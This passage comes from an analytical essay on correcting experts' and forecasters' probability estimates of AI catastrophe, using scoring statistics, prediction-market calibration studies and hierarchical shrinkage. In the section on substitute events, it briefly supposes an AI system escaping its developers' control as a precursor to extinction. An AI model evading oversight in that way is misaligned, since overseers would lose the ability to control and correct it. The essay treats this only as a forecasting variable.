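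| Probability of each event | Questions needed | Events expected among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 | 8 |
| 20% | 25 | 5 |
| 10% | 45 | 4 or 5 |
| 1% | about 400 | 4 |
| 0.1% | about 4,000 | 4 |

For rare events, the precision of the estimated shift depends almost entirely on how many of them happen. An organiser needs about four to happen, which is still few enough for chance to move the estimate. If two of 400 questions given a 1% probability came true instead of the expected four, the estimated shift would move by ln(2), or about 0.69.

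Far fewer questions are needed when the events are less rare. With 38 yes/no questions, the number the XPT had resolved by mid-2025, and a 20% probability for each event, the standard error of the estimated shift in log-odds is 0.41. A respondent who habitually doubles the odds has a shift of 0.69, so 38 outcomes would be enough to suspect the habit but not to be sure of it. Many of the XPT's real questions asked for quantities such as costs and test scores, which can carry more information than a yes or no, but several depended on the same trends and so provide less information than the same number of independent questions.

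Luck also makes rankings unreliable. MacKay compares a perfect forecaster with one who is always 10 percentage points off, on events with a 50% chance of happening. The worse forecaster gets the better Brier score 16% of the time over 100 questions and 2% of the time over 400. The same formula gives 27% over 38 questions. MacKay won a World Cup prediction tournament in the University of York's mathematics department by 0.002 on the Brier score, but attributes the win to luck. By MacKay's calculation, a winner needs a margin of about 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster.

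Picking a tournament's top scorer as the best forecaster is riskier than comparing two people. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) reports simulations of contests with many entrants of varying skill, in which the winner was less likely than intuition suggests to be among the best forecasters. A large field contains many middling forecasters, and one of them will often be lucky enough to win. An organiser with 38 outcomes for each respondent could still use everyone's record to make modest adjustments, but should not rely on the winner's forecast alone.

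### A bias measured on other subjects

The outcomes of 38 questions can give a rough estimate of how far a respondent's forecasts are shifted, but only for similar questions. The XPT's AI benchmarks would suggest that a typical respondent expects too little change, while its climate questions might suggest that the same person expects too much. Neither result shows whether a 3% probability of extinction is too high.

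Prediction markets, where the price of a contract that pays $1 if an event happens serves as a probability, show how much calibration can vary by subject. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on two such markets, Kalshi and Polymarket. For each subject and each time remaining before the outcome, Le estimated the slope that would best correct the prices. These are some of the slopes for Kalshi:

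| Subject | Under 1 hour left | 1 to 2 days | 1 week to 1 month | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

Slopes above 1 mean that prices were too close to 50%. Applying the lowest and highest slopes in the table to a 5% probability, with no shift, gives 12% and 0.5%. A borrowed correction can therefore be wrong by a factor of about 25 at 5%, and by more for rarer events.

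Le also fitted a model that predicts the slopes from subject, time remaining and trade size. It predicted left-out combinations well when it was fitted to other combinations with the same subject, explaining 71.5% of the variation in their slopes. Its predictions were poor when Le left out a whole subject, and the data include nothing on AI catastrophe.

Although there were an enormous number of trades, about half of the variation in the slopes came from estimation error, because thousands of trades may depend on one outcome. When Le treated all the trades on one event as a single cluster, the standard errors were about 50 times as large as when every trade counted as independent. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the trades carried only about as much information as 1/2,500 as many independent trades. A panel of thousands of respondents who all answer the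 same few questions has the same weakness, because extra respondents make the average opinion clearer but add no outcomes.

The markets are imperfect stand-ins for individuals because their traders change from one contract to the next. One person may carry the same habits from politics to weather more consistently than a crowd does. But experts' accuracy also varies by subject. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists did better than the generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change.

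The study gives some support for using short-run records within a subject, because accuracy fell faster with time on the topic where expertise had given no short-run advantage. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' advantage lasted. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, which analyses the same forecasts, reports that over 25 years the nuclear specialists gave a higher probability to a case that happened than to one that did not 97% of the time, compared with 89% for the generalists.

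This measure tests only ranking. A specialist who multiplied all their odds by ten would still score 97%, so the result cannot show an organiser who wants to correct experts' probabilities whether they are too high. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately excluded anything with less than a 5% chance of changing over 25 years.

A single event could change Tetlock and colleagues' verdict on the experts. The specialists' advantage grew when they rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and disappeared when they rescored them as if a nuclear war had broken out. A record based on a few dramatic outcomes therefore partly reflects which of them happened to occur.

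### Far from the data

Extrapolation adds another error, because a correction for a catastrophe forecast has to work at probabilities far lower than those in the record used to fit it. Suppose most of a respondent's scored answers were near 20%, a log odds of −1.4. An extinction forecast of 0.46% has a log odds of −5.4, which is 4 lower. If the estimated slope is wrong by 0.3, the corrected log odds are wrong by 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, and the odds by a factor of e^1.2, or 3.3.

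With the correction fixed so that it leaves 20% unchanged, the slope determines the result:

| True slope | Corrected log odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −1.39 − 0.7 × 4 = −4.19 | 1.5% |
| 1.0 | −1.39 − 1.0 × 4 = −5.39 | 0.46% |
| 1.3 | −1.39 − 1.3 × 4 = −6.59 | 0.14% |

Measuring the slope with a standard error of 0.3 takes about 70 resolved questions if a respondent's answers on questions near 20% have a standard deviation of 1 in log odds, so 0.3 is not a pessimistic figure. The shift would also have a standard error of 0.3, but its effect does not grow with distance from 20%, and including it would raise the combined factor only from 3.3 to 3.4. If the slope is off by two standard errors, the usual margin for a 95% range, the factor is 11.

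The calculation also assumes that the line stays straight. The two studies of prediction markets allow a rough test of this at low prices. Le fitted slopes to Polymarket prices between 5 and 95 cents, and the average for politics was 1.45. If that line continued to lower prices with no shift, buyers of contracts under 10 cents would lose at least 60% of their money on average.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, calculated the returns from buying such cheap contracts on Polymarket and holding them to the end. In politics, buyers would have lost 46% of the money they spent. The average loss was 16% when every contract counted equally. The extended line agrees in direction but overstates the correction, though its value falls within the margin of error on the 46%, which runs from 24% to 68%. The comparison is rough because the two studies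 used different periods and Le's corrections also include a shift.

Their results for all subjects together are among the best evidence available on calibration near 1%. Buyers of cheap contracts lost 19.3% of the money they spent, or 0.23 cents per contract, which implies an average price of about 1.2 cents. That is in the same range as many respondents' answers about AI. The contracts paid out about 0.96 cents on average, which suggests that buyers overstated small probabilities by about a quarter.

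Even 101 million purchases do not settle the size of this bias, or its sign. The 95% interval runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%. Buyers lost 6.3% when each contract counted equally, but gained 4.1% when each group of related contracts, such as all the candidates in one election, counted equally. Results also varied by subject. Weighted by money spent, cheap contracts lost 72% in finance and gained 25% in weather, but the weather gain became a 25% loss when each contract counted equally. An organiser who wanted to borrow a correction for forecasts near 1% could use these results to justify either raising or lowering them.

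Weather forecasts that are good in ordinary conditions can have a similar problem. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues found in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* that leading models of wind speed were not calibrated for extreme winds, and that training them to be better calibrated there made them worse on common outcomes. If the same holds for people, a single straight-line correction will not work for a respondent's answers at both 20% and 1%.

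### Shrinking a personal correction towards the group

Turner's study handled thin records with a hierarchical model, which pulls each personal correction towards the group's. In its simplest form, such a model works like this:

personal correction = group correction + weight × (measured shift − group correction)

weight = spread² / (spread² + error²)

The spread is how much respondents' real shifts differ from one another, and the error is the uncertainty in this respondent's measured shift. Both make the measured shifts vary, so the organiser finds the spread by subtracting the error's variance from the variance of the measured shifts. If the measured shifts have a standard deviation of 0.64 and each has an error of 0.41, the spread is √(0.64² − 0.41²), or about 0.5.

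If respondents' biases have a spread of 0.5 in log odds, then for someone with 38 yes/no questions at 20%, the squared error of the estimated bias is 0.16. The weight on that person's own record is therefore 0.25/(0.25 + 0.16), or about 60%. With five such questions the weight is 17%, and with none the person gets only the group's correction. If a record suggests that a respondent overstates log odds by 0.8 more than colleagues do, the model would lower that person's answer by an extra 0.48 after 38 questions but only 0.13 after five.

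In Le's market study, the slope for politics was 0.156 above the average for all subjects before allowing for estimation error. In a model that allowed for it, shrinkage reduced the difference to 0.107, about 69% of its original size.

The usual weight is based on the assumption that a respondent has the same bias on every subject. A more realistic model has a general bias and an additional bias specific to each subject. The organiser can measure only the sum of the two, on subjects other than catastrophe, and only the general bias carries over to catastrophe. The subject-specific bias adds to the weight's denominator, as error does. The last column of the table is calculated for a subject-specific bias with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as that of the general bias across respondents, and for questions that all come from one subject.

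| Resolved questions at 20% | Error in the measured shift | Share kept if the bias is the same everywhere | Share kept if half of its variance is peculiar to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 1.1 | 17% | 14% |
| 38 | 0.41 | 60% | 38% |
| 400 | 0.13 | 94% | 48% |

More questions of the same kind cannot raise the last column above 50%. Spreading the questions over several subjects would help, because the parts specific to each subject would partly cancel.

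Shrinkage protects an organiser from over-correcting people with short records, but it does not supply the group correction, and there are no outcomes from which to estimate AI specialists' average bias on AI catastrophe either. If everyone's record is equally long, shrinkage leaves the geometric mean of odds where the group correction alone would put it, because the personal differences from the group average sum to zero.

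### Substitutes for the missing outcome

Other events can stand in for catastrophe. Each substitute is useful only if a further assumption holds.

| Substitute | What it could reveal about a respondent | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller AI disasters | Whether they over- or underrate harm from AI | Errors about small harms resemble errors about enormous ones |
| Precursors, such as an AI system evading its developers' control | Whether they judge the early steps well | People who are right about early steps are right about the later ones |
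| Questions that assume slow or rapid AI progress | Whether they understand what AI progress leads to | Progress affects ordinary harms and catastrophe in similar ways |
| Other rare risks | Whether they overstate small probabilities in general | The habit carries over to AI |

An organiser can learn about respondents from an event only to the extent that they disagreed about it beforehand. In the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, the median probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters. Both groups thought that if it happened at all, there was a 50% chance it would happen by 2035, which implies probabilities of about 31% and 35% by that year. If it happens by then, the likelihood ratio between the groups is only 1.1. Both groups also gave a median probability of 50% that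 the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would block the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, so that outcome cannot favour either group, though it could still separate individuals.

The size of the disasters is a harder problem. Astronomers know how the frequency of asteroid impacts falls with size, but nobody knows this for AI disasters. A catastrophe that killed 800 million people would be 16 million times as deadly as one that killed 50. If the frequency of disasters fell with the square root of the number of deaths, the larger one would be 4,000 times rarer. If it fell with the fourth root, the larger one would be about 63 times rarer. A respondent could therefore be exactly right about the smaller event and wrong about the larger one by a factor of about 60.

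The causes may differ as well. LEAP's forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from errors AI introduced into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. If early disasters prompt governments to act, as some forecasters expected, a small one would lower the risk of a large one.

A precursor is an event that would have to happen on the way to a catastrophe. Suppose two respondents agree that AI could cause extinction only if a system first escaped its developers' control. One gives a 30% chance of escape by 2030 and a 10% chance of extinction if that happens, or 3% overall. The other gives 10% and 3.8%, or 0.38% overall. If a system does escape by 2030, the likelihood ratio favours the first respondent by 3 to 1, as strongly as 41 centuries of survival would favour the second.

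After the escape, their estimates of extinction would be 10% and 3.8%, so the gap would have shrunk from a factor of 7.9 to 2.6. The precursor could not test the remaining disagreement, which concerns later steps such as disempowerment in Carlsmith's chain. Precursors are still the best of these substitutes for AI, because they test beliefs that respondents use to reach their answers.

Experts disagree more about how AI progress will affect the economy than about how fast it will be, so a conditional question that fixes the speed directly addresses at least that dispute. LEAP asked what cybercrime losses Americans would report to the FBI in 2031. The median expert said $46 billion if AI progress to 2030 is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The survey also asked about 2026 and 2028, so some outcomes will be known before 2030. But an organiser won't know until 2030 which set of answers to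 score, and can never score the other set.

Half of each respondent's answers will therefore never be checked against an outcome. The $24 billion difference between the scenarios, which is the respondent's estimate of the effect of AI progress, will remain untested even after the outcome is known. A respondent who correctly forecasts $70 billion may have understood AI, or may have misjudged both its effect and the underlying growth of fraud in ways that cancelled out. Many of LEAP's forecasters expected losses to grow through deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages. Knowing how well such fraud works is little help in judging whether AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

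Questions with short deadlines about dangers other than AI could help show whether a respondent generally overstates small probabilities. *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, a 2022 forecasting exercise on nuclear risk, asked experienced forecasters whether Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon before 2023, and whether Russia and the United States would fight a full-scale nuclear war by then. Neither happened. Each such non-event favours a respondent who said 1% over one who said 5% by a likelihood ratio of only 1.04, so it would take 56 independent non-events to reach 10 to 1.

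An organiser could learn more from several hundred unrelated and less dramatic events, each with roughly a 1% chance of happening within a year, such as the failure of a particular large bank or a record flood on a particular river. With four hundred of them, the organiser could estimate a respondent's shift to within 0.5. With a spread of 0.5 between people, the hierarchical model would keep half of the personal difference, or a third if bias also varied by subject as in the table above. At two minutes a question, this would take each respondent about 13 hours, much less than the 80 hours the median sceptic spent on the adversarial collaboration. Most of the answers would be close to the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe, so the correction would need little extrapolation.

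The XPT's pattern of high answers across several risks is some reason to expect a general habit of answering high. But good calibration on bank failures may not carry over to AI catastrophe, because respondents can look up how often banks fail and have no such frequency for AI. The Forecasting Research Institute lists methods for improving low-probability forecasts among its coming projects. A set of questions about rare events would show whether its panellists can tell 1% from 0.1% when they have a frequency to consult, but the surveys on AI ask them to do this without one, which is harder.
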